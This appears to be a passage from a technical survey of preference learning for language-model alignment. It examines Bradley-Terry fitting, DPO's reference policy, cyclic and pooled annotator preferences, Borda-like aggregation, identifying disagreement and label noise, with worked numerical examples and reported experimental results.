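Fitting a Bradley-Terry model always returns scores, even when no set of scores can explain the comparisons. Edited responses can produce a cycle, as shown earlier, and a single set of scores usually can't explain pooled labels from people with different tastes either. The scores are then an approximation that depends on how often the developer compared each pair, so two developers who consult the same judges can end up with different policies.

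### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues show what the usual loss measures in this case. With unlimited data, it equals a constant plus a multiple of the average, over the compared pairs, of

KL(ω(y beats y′ | x) ‖ σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))).

The first probability is the true win rate in the data (the conditional preference distribution), and the second is the win rate that the scores predict. Minimising the loss therefore *projects* the data onto the family of Bradley-Terry models, which means it finds the model closest to the data, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs.

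Suppose every response has its own free score, and let w_ij be the share of comparisons that are between responses i and j. At the best fit, every response i satisfies

Σ_j w_ij σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_j w_ij ω_ij.

The left side is the share of all comparisons that i should win according to the scores, and the right side is the share it actually wins. The fitted scores match each response's total wins but can be wrong about which opponents it beats.

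To test this, Pukdee and colleagues returned to their artificial problem with 16 responses. They picked cycles of three responses and shifted some wins within each cycle so that the first response beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first more often than before. These shifts leave every response's total wins unchanged, so the closest Bradley-Terry model still has the original scores, but it no longer gives the right win rates.

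| Training triplets | Score error, original data | Score error, shifted data | Win-rate error, original data | Win-rate error, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The score error is the root-mean-square distance from the original scores, and the win-rate error is the average absolute error in the predicted probabilities. The scores approached the same values with both kinds of data, but the win rates stayed less accurate with the shifted data. The last win-rate error, 0.066, was down from 0.072 with a quarter of the data, so only part of it is error that more data could never remove.

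### A cycle, and what scores lose

Suppose response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and the three pairs occur equally often. Every response then wins half of its comparisons, 70% against one opponent and 30% against the other. Equal scores predict the same totals, and since the loss is convex, no other scores fit as well. The log-ratio rewards in DPO must then be equal, so DPO returns the reference policy. The average loss stays at its starting value of 0.693, although a model that predicted the true win rates would reach 0.611. A trainer who looked only at the loss might conclude that the judge chooses at random.

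The result changes if one pair makes up 80% of the comparisons and the other two pairs make up 10% each. When the frequent pair is A and B, the best scores are 0.34 for A, 0 for C and −0.34 for B. These scores predict that A beats C 58% of the time, whereas it really wins 30%. The table gives the DPO optimum at β = 0.1 for the usual reference policy:

| Most frequent comparison | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
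| None (all equally frequent) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| A with B | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| B with C | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| C with A | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The judge is the same in every row, but the choice of pairs determines which response wins. If a Bradley-Terry score existed, the choice of pairs would affect only how quickly we learn it, provided the pairs are connected.

A *general preference model* avoids this by taking both responses as input and predicting the win rate directly. It requires only that the probabilities of the two outcomes sum to one, so it can assign 70% to each pair in the cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2025) does this by giving each response a vector instead of a single number. For example, we can reproduce all three win rates by spacing A, B and C evenly around a circle and setting the log-odds between two responses to 0.98 times the sine of the angle between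 them.

Under a general preference model, however, the best response depends on the opponent. Against responses from the reference policy, A wins 44% of the time, B 60% and C 46%, if we count a response as winning half the time against itself. A trainer who wanted to beat the reference as often as possible would choose B every time. But A beats B 70% of the time, so a second round of training against the new policy would choose A, and a third would choose C. A policy that writes each response a third of the time wins exactly 50% of the time against any opponent, and every other policy loses to some opponent more than half the time.

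Pooled comparisons can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. If three annotators rank the responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a two-thirds majority. Pooling consistent rankings can't produce our 70% cycle, though. Any one ranking can contain at most two of those three preferences, so the three win rates can sum to at most 200%, and ours sum to 210%.

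### Two annotators with opposite tastes

Dumoulin and colleagues studied a simpler kind of pooling with two simulated coffee drinkers, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot. For each comparison, they picked one drinker at random, offered that drinker two coffees at random temperatures, and recorded the choice but not who made it. Each drinker followed the Luce rule. A model that assumed a single annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither drinker wanted.

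For example, suppose there are three temperatures, and the first drinker's distribution is 0.908 for iced, 0.091 for lukewarm and 0.001 for hot, while the second drinker's is the reverse. The first drinker picks iced over lukewarm 91% of the time, and the second picks lukewarm over iced 99% of the time. With equal numbers of labels from each drinker, lukewarm beats iced 54% of the time and hot 54% of the time, and iced and hot tie. The fitted preference distribution is then 0.315 for iced, 0.370 for lukewarm and 0.315 for hot, which puts lukewarm first although each drinker gives it a probability of only 0.091.

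In this example, a Bradley-Terry model fits the pooled win rates perfectly, so a good fit doesn't show that a single set of preferences produced the labels. More often, pooling judges who each follow a Bradley-Terry model gives win rates that no Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, and projecting those win rates onto such a model adds further distortion.

Dumoulin and colleagues repeated the experiment with their short-sentence and long-sentence language models. When the two models took turns labelling 32,768 pairs, the policy trained on their labels wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either model did. When they instead used a single annotator whose distribution was an equal mixture of the two models, the policy learned to write both short and long sentences. Two people who each like one thing therefore produce different labels from one person who likes both. Dumoulin and colleagues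 separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had supplied each label, but the same approach failed with the language models.

### An aggregate that resembles a vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, or a momentary lapse. The paper proves that if all pairs are equally common, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate against the alternatives. This follows from the condition on total wins, since a response with a higher score has a higher predicted average win rate, and the predicted averages must match the real ones. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, an old voting rule.

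The Borda count can disagree with the average of people's utilities. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, an assistant helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, but the minority who qualify badly need that information. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10, mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2 units but loses 80% of comparisons. If the minority gained only 2 units, mentioning it would lower average utility by 0.4 units, yet the labels would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

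Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the Borda result to DPO and to responses drawn from any fixed distribution. DPO's ratio π/π_ref ranks responses by how often they beat a response drawn from the same distribution as the data. They give an example with three equally common types of reader, each following a Bradley-Terry model:

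| Summary | Readers who like long | Readers who like short | Others | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it beats each of the other two 50.3% of the time. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, a policy based on the average rewards would produce it 2% of the time. DPO's policy would produce it 36% of the time, more often than either of the other summaries.

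The distribution of responses can also change the order. In another of their examples, two types of user give three responses these rewards:

- first type: 6, 1 and 4;
- second type: 3, 9 and 4.

The second response has the highest average and narrowly beats the first. DPO ranks the second response above the first when the third makes up 2% of the data, but ranks the first above the second when the third makes up 4%, because the first does better than the second against the third. This happens even with unlimited data that covers every pair.

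Shirali and colleagues found similar reversals in survey data. They used 5,101 Americans' answers about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle to estimate rewards for groups with different political leanings. The Borda count ranked a middling answer first, whereas average reward was highest for "not at all likely", and a modest change in the distribution of alternatives changed the Borda winner. These rewards depend on a model of how the answers arose, so the example shows that realistic disagreement could cause a reversal but not how often this happens in preference datasets.

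Which aggregate is better depends on what the trainer wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students but might protect everyone else from a few people with dangerous preferences. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average, and prove that under weak conditions only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives a ranking that doesn't depend on the arbitrary constant in each type's reward. But averaging rewards also requires assuming that a unit of reward means the same thing for different people.

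The instructions given to labellers can be hidden context too. Anthropic's dialogue dataset combines labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, and Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted reward models to each set and to both together. The model fitted to the helpfulness labels scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 3.7% for the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for both.

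Their method predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of one score. A wide distribution suggests that the labels conflict. Ranking each response by the low end of its distribution reduced the figure for the combined data to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method doesn't require a record of which instructions applied, but it relies on assumptions about how scores vary between contexts.

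### What a 60% win rate can mean

Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons. Every annotator might be unsure and choose A 60% of the time, or 60% of them might always choose A while the rest always choose B. If each label comes from a different, unidentified annotator, the labels have the same distribution in both cases, so a trainer can't use them to tell the cases apart. The trainer might treat the disagreement as noise in the first case but offer different answers to different people in the second.

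Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe exactly what such labels leave open. They code a choice of A as +1, a choice of B as −1 and no preference as 0. A forced choice turns each 0 into a coin toss. For a given pair, they define three quantities:

- μ, the average response over all annotators;
- τ, the variance between annotators' own average responses, which measures lasting disagreement;
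- α, the probability that an annotator has no preference.

The win rate is (1 + μ)/2, so forced choices identify μ. They prove that the other two can take any non-negative values that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

For a 60% win rate, μ is 0.2, but the share with no preference could be anything up to 80%, and lasting disagreement could be anything up to 0.96. The theorem doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model or any other scoring rule, so a better reward model wouldn't narrow these ranges. It does assume that undecided annotators are equally likely to choose either response. If they tended to choose, say, the longer one, even μ would be uncertain.

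### Feedback that narrows the possibilities

Asking the same annotator twice identifies τ. Saravanan and colleagues prove that two different annotators disagree more often than one annotator disagrees with themselves, and that the difference is exactly τ/2. Allowing annotators to answer "no preference" identifies α. Four groups of annotators show why we may need both:

| Annotators | A's win rate | Same person gives two different answers | "No preference", if allowed |
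|---|---|---|---|
| All choose A 60% of the time | 60% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always choose A, 40% always B | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Half choose A 80% of the time, half 40% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 20% always choose A, 80% have no preference | 60% | 40% | 80% |

In every group, two different people disagree 48% of the time. Repeating questions can't distinguish the last two groups, and offering a "no preference" option can't distinguish the first three.

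The result for repeated questions assumes that the two answers are independent once we know the annotator. People who remember their first answer would appear more decided than they are. We also can't tell from a large τ whether annotators hold different values or have read the instructions differently.

Estimating these quantities for a single pair takes many labels. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary labels per pair and up to 64 of each richer kind to try to tell whether each pair's disagreement was noise, a lasting split or a lack of preference. Ordinary labels alone did little better than chance, and only the combination of repeats and abstentions reliably separated all three cases. A developer with only one label per pair could estimate the average τ over a dataset by collecting a few repeats on each of many pairs, because the difference between the two disagreement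 rates can be averaged across pairs.

Even if we know τ for every pair, we can't tell which groups of annotators exist. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue that two-way comparisons are not enough to identify the groups and that trainers need "ternary" preferences, which compare three responses. Suppose half the annotators rank the coffees iced, lukewarm, hot, and the other half rank them in the reverse order. Every pair then splits evenly. The same would happen if half ranked them lukewarm, iced, hot and the other half hot, iced, lukewarm. We could tell these cases apart by asking each annotator to rank all three, because lukewarm is always in the middle in the first case and iced is in the second.

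Knowing which annotator supplied each label also helps, although it doesn't make direct training easy. Shirali and colleagues show that two labelled pairs from each annotator allow an approximate correction to the DPO loss. If every type of annotator labels every pair, training with a suitable loss converges to the policy for average reward, but they prove that any such loss can use only the pairs on which all types agree. A trainer who wants to use all the data has to fit a separate reward model for each type.

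### Estimating a win rate instead

Another approach is to choose a goal that doesn't require a score. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) aims for a policy with a high win rate against the reference policy, meaning that its responses are often preferred to the reference policy's. This win rate exists even when preferences are cyclic, divided or noisy. The method estimates it using a model of the preference probabilities and an estimate of the reference policy that generated the recorded responses. With unlimited data, the estimated win rate is correct if at least one of these two is correct.

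The calculation starts with the win rate that the preference model predicts for the new policy. It then adds the model's average error on the recorded labels, weighting each pair by π(y)/π_ref(y), where y is the response being scored. If the preference model is right, its errors average to zero under any weights. The preference model can also be wrong as long as the reference policy is right, because the weights then make the recorded pairs representative of the new policy, and the correction cancels the preference model's bias.

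In the 70% cycle, consider a policy that always writes B, which beats the reference 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equally frequent pairs predicts 50%:

| Preference model | Assumed probability of B under the reference | Prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (wrong) | 0.3 (right) | 50% | +10 points | 60% |
| True win rates | 0.6 (wrong) | 60% | 0 | 60% |
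| Bradley-Terry (wrong) | 0.6 (wrong) | 50% | +5 points | 55% |

The method therefore protects against a false Bradley-Terry assumption, but it doesn't recover a score or an annotator's distribution. It would give the same 60% whether the annotators were individually unsure or disagreed with each other. In practice, the weights can also make the estimate very noisy, even with the right reference policy. A policy can easily make a long response a million times as likely as the reference does, and a few recorded pairs would then dominate the correction.

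## Which reading do real datasets support?

Both readings fit the labels equally well, so we can't use fit to choose between them. Researchers have instead trained policies under each reading and asked an outside judge which writes better responses. When the reference term was the only difference between the two scores, the judge preferred the responses of the policy trained with a reference. This is a good reason to keep the reference in the loss, but much weaker evidence about what the annotators' preferences describe.

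### One dataset, two scores

Won and colleagues made this comparison in the May version of their paper. They trained the base version of Mistral 7B v0.3 to imitate example answers and used the result as the reference policy. They then trained it further on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro (about 100,000 pairs made with language models). Some runs used DPO's score, β log(π/π_ref), and others used β log π, which has no reference. They tried each score with β at 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, for five passes through the data.

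A 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored the policies' responses to 1,000 test prompts. After each pass, Won and colleagues took the best average score among the four values of β and subtracted the reference policy's average. The log-ratio score consistently performed better on both datasets. They conclude that these preferences are better understood as encoding the change from the reference than the target itself.

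This conclusion assumes that the policy with the higher score is closer to the target. But a policy that always wrote the highest-scoring response would score higher than both targets, even though it is not the target under either reading. The Skywork model was also trained on preference data, so its scores predict which response people or other models would choose.

The UltraFeedback ratings can't reflect a judgement about this reference policy either, because GPT-4 produced them in 2023, well before Won and colleagues trained the policy. The difference reading can still hold in the sense of the filter described earlier, but in that case the trainer's choice of target makes it appropriate. The labels would be the same if the trainer had chosen a different target.

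### When does the reference raise the judge's score?

The result of such a test depends heavily on the reference. We can see this by moving gradually from one target to the other. Let

π_t ∝ π_ref^t (p*)^(1/β),

where t = 0 gives the direct target and t = 1 gives the difference target. If R is the judge's score, the average score changes along the path at the rate

d/dt E_{π_t}[R] = Cov_{π_t}(R, log π_ref).

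The average score therefore rises wherever the responses that the reference makes likely also tend to score well. The earlier three-response example shows both possibilities. The scores are 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C, and β is 1:

| Reference policy | Difference target | Its average score | Direct target's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.250, 0.375, 0.375) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
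| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.774, 0.194, 0.032) | 1.21 | 0.99 |

The two rows have the same labels and the same direct target, but the direct target wins with the first reference and loses with the second. The comparison is effectively between the reference policy and a uniform one. For real text, a uniform policy produces random strings of tokens, so almost any trained model should be a better reference, whatever the annotators were thinking.

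Neither run in the experiment would have got as far as producing random strings, because both started from the same fluent model and trained for only a few passes. But the two losses weight the pairs differently from the first step. DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 at the start. Without the reference, the weight depends on which response the starting model already gives a higher probability. With β = 0.1 and a log-margin of 46.7, one standard deviation in Yang and colleagues' data, a pair gets a weight of 0.009 if the model already orders it correctly and 0.991 if it orders it wrongly.

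Long responses have low probabilities, so the longer response will have won in many of the heavily weighted pairs. The model may then learn to write longer responses. This would explain why Liu and colleagues' Mistral model wrote answers about twice as long when they trained it without a reference.

The same β allows different amounts of change from the reference, so comparing the targets at equal β isn't fair. In the first row of the table, the direct target's KL divergence from the reference is 0.78, compared with 0.14 for the difference target. Taking the best of four β values reduces this problem, but the four values that suit one score may not suit the other. A stricter test would search for each score's best range separately, then compare policies at the same divergence from the reference. It would also repeat the training with several random seeds, since Won and colleagues used a single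 fixed seed.

Even then, a difference in scores could come from the optimisation instead of the target. The losses in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* all share DPO's target but produced models of noticeably different quality.

### Other experiments with and without a reference

Liu and colleagues' 2024 experiments, described earlier, point the same way, since their Mistral model also did worse without a reference. They tell us more about the two readings when they change the reference and keep the labels fixed. If the labels described the change from one particular model, we would expect that model to make the best reference. Instead, both of their models did best with a reference stronger than their own starting model, as if the labels supplied a similar correction to whatever model training started from. A stronger reference did not always help,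 since Tulu 2 did worse with the stronger Mistral model than with its own starting model.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO, which uses a length-normalised score without a reference, slightly outscored DPO on both benchmarks. Won and colleagues' comparison is therefore evidence against β log π as a score for text, but not against every score that leaves out the reference.

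Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025), in *DPL*, describe length normalisation as a surrogate for the reference. We can see how far this is true by imagining a reference that gives every token the same probability c. Its log-probability for a response is |y| log c, so the log-ratio reward becomes

β(log π(y|x) + |y| log(1/c)).

This adds a fixed amount for each token, whereas length normalisation divides by the number of tokens. Both corrections stop long answers from losing merely because they are long. A real reference also reflects which wordings and topics are common, and neither correction provides that information.

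They say the same of ORPO's odds score, β log(π/(1 − π)), in which 1 − π replaces the reference. If π is the probability of a whole response, 1 − π is almost exactly 1 for anything longer than a few words, so the score is practically the same as β log π. The 1 − π term changes the score noticeably only if π is an average per token.

Their own method, DPL (Diverse Preference Learning), has no reference policy. Its loss adds two terms to the comparison of the responses, one that trains the model to imitate good responses and one that makes bad responses less likely. They report that DPL did better than KTO, which does use a reference, in tests with the small Phi-3-Mini model. The imitation term probably does some of what a reference would otherwise do to keep the model's writing fluent. If so, part of the reference's advantage in Won and colleagues' test may come from preserving fluency, which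 has little to do with the meaning of the labels.

The October revision of Won and colleagues' paper adds experiments with Qwen3-4B, a newer and smaller model. The same team ran these experiments, so they extend the original study but don't independently replicate it.

### The entropy of the change

Won and colleagues also study what kind of change from the reference to the target real preferences imply. They measure it by the entropy of the DID, the normalised ratio of the target to the reference. The entropy of a distribution q is the average of −log q(y) over responses y drawn from q. They expect the DID to have low entropy when preferences concern one narrow matter, such as factual correctness, and high entropy when preferences mix style, helpfulness and safety.

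According to their theory, the DID of a fully trained DPO policy is proportional to (p*)^(1/β). A policy trained with the score β log π should converge to the same distribution, so they used such policies to estimate its entropy. They sampled four responses to each of 1,000 training prompts and averaged the negative log-probabilities. The results are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

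| β | UltraFeedback | Magpie-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 696 | 882 |
| 0.1 | 620 | 694 |
| 0.05 | 611 | 731 |
| 0.02 | 464 | 710 |
| Reference policy | about 374 | about 410 to 420 |

Every estimate of the DID's entropy is higher than the reference policy's entropy. When Won and colleagues trained ordinary DPO policies on the same data, the chosen responses became less likely, which is the likelihood displacement discussed earlier. They argue that a DID with higher entropy than the reference *smooths* the policy, moving probability away from its most likely responses. The chosen responses tend to be among those, so they lose probability. On this view, displacement is part of learning to follow instructions well. Razin and colleagues instead traced it to similarity between the chosen and rejected responses, and found cases where it did harm.

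The measurements are hard to interpret, partly because they cover whole responses. If each token contributes the same entropy, doubling a response's length doubles its entropy. Policies trained without a reference may write longer answers, as Liu and colleagues' model did, and the extra length alone could account for much of the gap. Entropy per token would be a better comparison.

The estimates also don't quite match the theory. Lowering β raises p* to a higher power, which concentrates it, so the entropy should never rise as β falls. For UltraFeedback it falls at every step, but for Magpie-Pro it rises from 694 to 731 as β drops from 0.1 to 0.05. These policies had probably not converged, in which case the figures are for partly trained networks.

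A deeper problem with the theoretical quantity is that the DID is uniform over all strings when the target equals the reference. For 400-token responses from a vocabulary of 32,000, its entropy would be about 4,100 nats, far above any figure in the table. Won and colleagues avoid this by assuming that strings with almost no probability under the reference also have almost none under the DID. Their estimates are plausible as measurements of ordinary text because the networks started from a fluent model and stayed close to it.

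A high-entropy DID does not always mean smoothing either, even when every response is sensible. Suppose we sharpen the reference (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) by raising its probabilities to the power 1.5 and rescaling, which gives (0.05, 0.25, 0.70). The DID is then proportional to the square root of the reference. Its entropy is 1.04, higher than the reference's 0.90, although the policy has become more concentrated. When the new policy is a power of the reference, the DID's entropy is lower than the reference's only if the power is greater than 2. Won and colleagues present the link as a qualitative argument and acknowledge that it needs formal treatment.

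### A variant that sharpens the policy

DPO-PG, short for projected gradient, was designed to test whether entropy matters for what a model learns. Ordinary DPO can widen the gap between two responses by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls more. Each DPO-PG update is meant to make the chosen response more likely. The method starts with the direction that would do this fastest and removes any part that would also make the rejected response more likely.

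For example, suppose a model has two parameters. The chosen response's log-probability rises fastest in the direction (2, 1), and the rejected response's rises fastest in the direction (1, 0). Moving along (2, 1) would raise both. Removing the part that lies along (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), a direction that still raises the chosen response's log-probability but leaves the rejected one's unchanged. Small enough steps in this direction always reduce the DPO loss.

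Won and colleagues then needed the entropy of the DID for particular trained policies. Calculating it directly requires summing π(y)/π_ref(y) over all responses, and they found that sampled estimates of this sum varied too much to be useful. They instead made source-labelled pairs, with the trained policy writing the chosen responses and the reference writing the rejected ones. The score that explains such pairs is log(π/π_ref), so another policy trained on them, with its own log-probability as the score, should converge to the DID. They trained this policy on 40,000 prompts and measured its entropy on 1,000 others.

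The table shows the results for Mistral on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Magpie-G27 is a dataset built for these experiments. Gemma 2 27B answered each prompt five times, and the answers that the Skywork reward model scored highest and lowest form a pair.

| Training | Entropy, Magpie-Pro | Arena-Hard, Magpie-Pro | Entropy, Magpie-G27 | Arena-Hard, Magpie-G27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 426 | 18.5% | 463 | 30.0% |
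| DPO, β = 0.1 | 236 (unstable) | 23.4% | 434 | 27.7% |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 376 | 22.4% | 421 | 27.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.02 | 334 | 20.1% | 651 | 25.4% |
| DPO-PG | 264 | 19.6% | 324 | 24.0% |

DPO-PG had a lower entropy than DPO in every case but one, the figure of 236, which Won and colleagues flag as a possible outlier. If the estimating policy has learned the DID, the responses it makes more likely should have higher ratios π/π_ref. To check this, they sampled four responses per prompt and fitted a line. In this case, the slope had the right sign for only 28.1% of prompts, the lowest share of any configuration, compared with 80.4% for DPO at β = 0.02 on Magpie-G27. They attribute this to instability in training the estimating policy. That seems reasonable, since a policy that had learned nothing should get the sign right about half the time.

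The other figures also have problems. The first table's estimates of the same theoretical quantity for DPO on Magpie-Pro are about two to three times as high. Most of the new values are below the reference policy's 410 to 420, which on Won and colleagues' account would mean that DPO had sharpened the policy. The two procedures used different prompts, so the comparison isn't exact, but a gap this large suggests that at least one of them is unreliable. The second procedure also used greedy decoding, so, as with Geng and colleagues' data, the formula for source-labelled pairs no longer gives a useful ratio.

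DPO usually did better than DPO-PG on general instruction-following. On Arena-Hard, many of the differences for Mistral were small relative to the 95% intervals of about ±2 points, and Mistral trained on Magpie-Pro scored lower with DPO at β = 0.2 than with DPO-PG. The gap was larger for Gemma 2 9B trained on Magpie-Pro, which scored 33.8% to 36.7% with DPO and 24.9% with DPO-PG. When trained on Magpie-G27, Gemma scored 32.1% to 40.8% with DPO and 31.2% with DPO-PG. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, DPO-PG's rating was 7 to 25 Elo points below DPO's in every comparison, with intervals of roughly ±10 to ±18 points.

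DPO-PG did better on knowledge, which Won and colleagues tested with eight question-answering benchmarks, including MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K. They summarised the results by *mean reciprocal rank*, which averages a score of 1 for first place on a benchmark, a half for second, a third for third, and so on. This measures how consistently a method ranks near the top but ignores margins, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of ten points.

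They conclude that high-entropy changes help a model follow general instructions and low-entropy changes help it answer factual questions. The abstract of the October revision repeats this. However, the pattern disappears among the DPO policies alone, where the policy with the highest entropy had the lowest Arena-Hard score on both datasets. The conclusion therefore depends on comparing DPO with DPO-PG, which differ in more than entropy. DPO-PG uses neither the reference policy nor β in its updates and resembles imitation of the chosen responses. Imitation might preserve factual knowledge better than DPO for reasons unrelated to the DID.

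### How much of a ranking real pairs determine

Each reading is useful only if real data determine the scores reasonably well. Pukdee and colleagues compared four public datasets on this point. They fitted a Bradley-Terry score to 10,000 pairs from each dataset, using a linear function of the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and keeping the language model fixed. They then tested all four scores on the same UltraFeedback pairs.

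HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dialogue dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety, and SHP comes from votes on Reddit comments. Here, connectivity measures how well the training comparisons would expose errors that matter for the test pairs.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
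| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues interpret the results as support for their theory. The two safety-related datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, have large margins but low connectivity, and they do worst. The researchers attribute the low connectivity to a difference in subject, since the test pairs are mostly general requests. SHP has the highest connectivity, but UltraFeedback has larger margins and does best.

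Four datasets are too few to show how much each factor contributes. UltraFeedback also had the advantage that its training and test pairs came from the same source, which might be enough to explain why it ranked first. PKU-SafeRLHF has a smaller margin and lower connectivity than HH-RLHF, so under the theory, its accuracy should be lower. It is slightly higher, although the difference is about the size of the sampling error.

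The accuracy figures measure agreement with another reward model, because Pukdee and colleagues replaced the labels on the test pairs with those of Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model. This holds all four scores to the same standard. It also removes the noise, cycles and disagreements that human labels contain, because a reward model that scores each response separately always ranks them consistently. We therefore can't infer that a score trained on UltraFeedback would match 82% of people's choices. GPT-4's ratings determined the UltraFeedback training labels, so some of the 18% of errors may be cases where those ratings differ from the Skywork labels.

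The accuracy also doesn't test the sizes of the score gaps, which DPO's optimum depends on. If the margins in the table are differences between fitted scores, even the smallest average, 8.8, would imply that the higher-scoring response wins 99.98% of the time. Those scores ranked at least 18% of the test pairs wrongly, so we shouldn't treat gaps of this size as estimates of how strongly anyone prefers one response to the other.

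### Ties, disagreement and wrong labels

Many recorded preferences are weak or absent. Nath and colleagues report that GPT-4 gave equal or nearly equal ratings to the two responses in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. The triplet still marks one response as chosen, and DPO trains on the pair like any other. If the choice between tied responses is arbitrary, even a perfect score can match it only half the time, so it could match at most about 91.5% of the original labels (all of the clear cases and half of the ties).

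Errors in human labels may lower the maximum accuracy a score can reach. By the earlier estimate, each InstructGPT contractor picked the better response about 84% of the time, so a score that always identified the better response would match only about 84% of their labels. That estimate comes from one group of contractors in 2022, and better instructions or easier pairs could raise it.

Disagreement doesn't prove that any label is wrong, because people may have different tastes. But labelling errors do occur, and their effect on the target is easy to calculate. Suppose A really beats B 80% of the time and a fault in the labelling process reverses 10% of all labels at random. A then wins 74% of the recorded comparisons:

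0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The estimated score difference falls from 1.39 to 1.05. At β = 0.1, the correct labels would multiply A's probability relative to B by about a million, and the faulty ones by about 35,000. The change is still in the right direction, but it is too small by a factor of about 30.

Random errors can also make a true Bradley-Terry model appear false. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A should beat C 94% of the time, but the errors reduce the observed rate to 85%. The score gaps estimated from the A-B and B-C comparisons then add up to 2.09, while the direct comparison of A and C gives 1.76. No set of scores fits all three observed win rates exactly, even though the judge's real preferences follow the model.

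When a dataset includes ratings as well as choices, trainers can use the ratings to decide how to handle each tie. In DPL, Nath and colleagues drop the comparison when the two ratings are nearly equal. Instead, the model imitates the recorded winner if GPT-4 rated both responses 7 or above on a ten-point scale, and only learns to make the recorded loser less likely if both were rated below 4. The ratings are needed because two excellent answers can produce the same comparison as two terrible ones.
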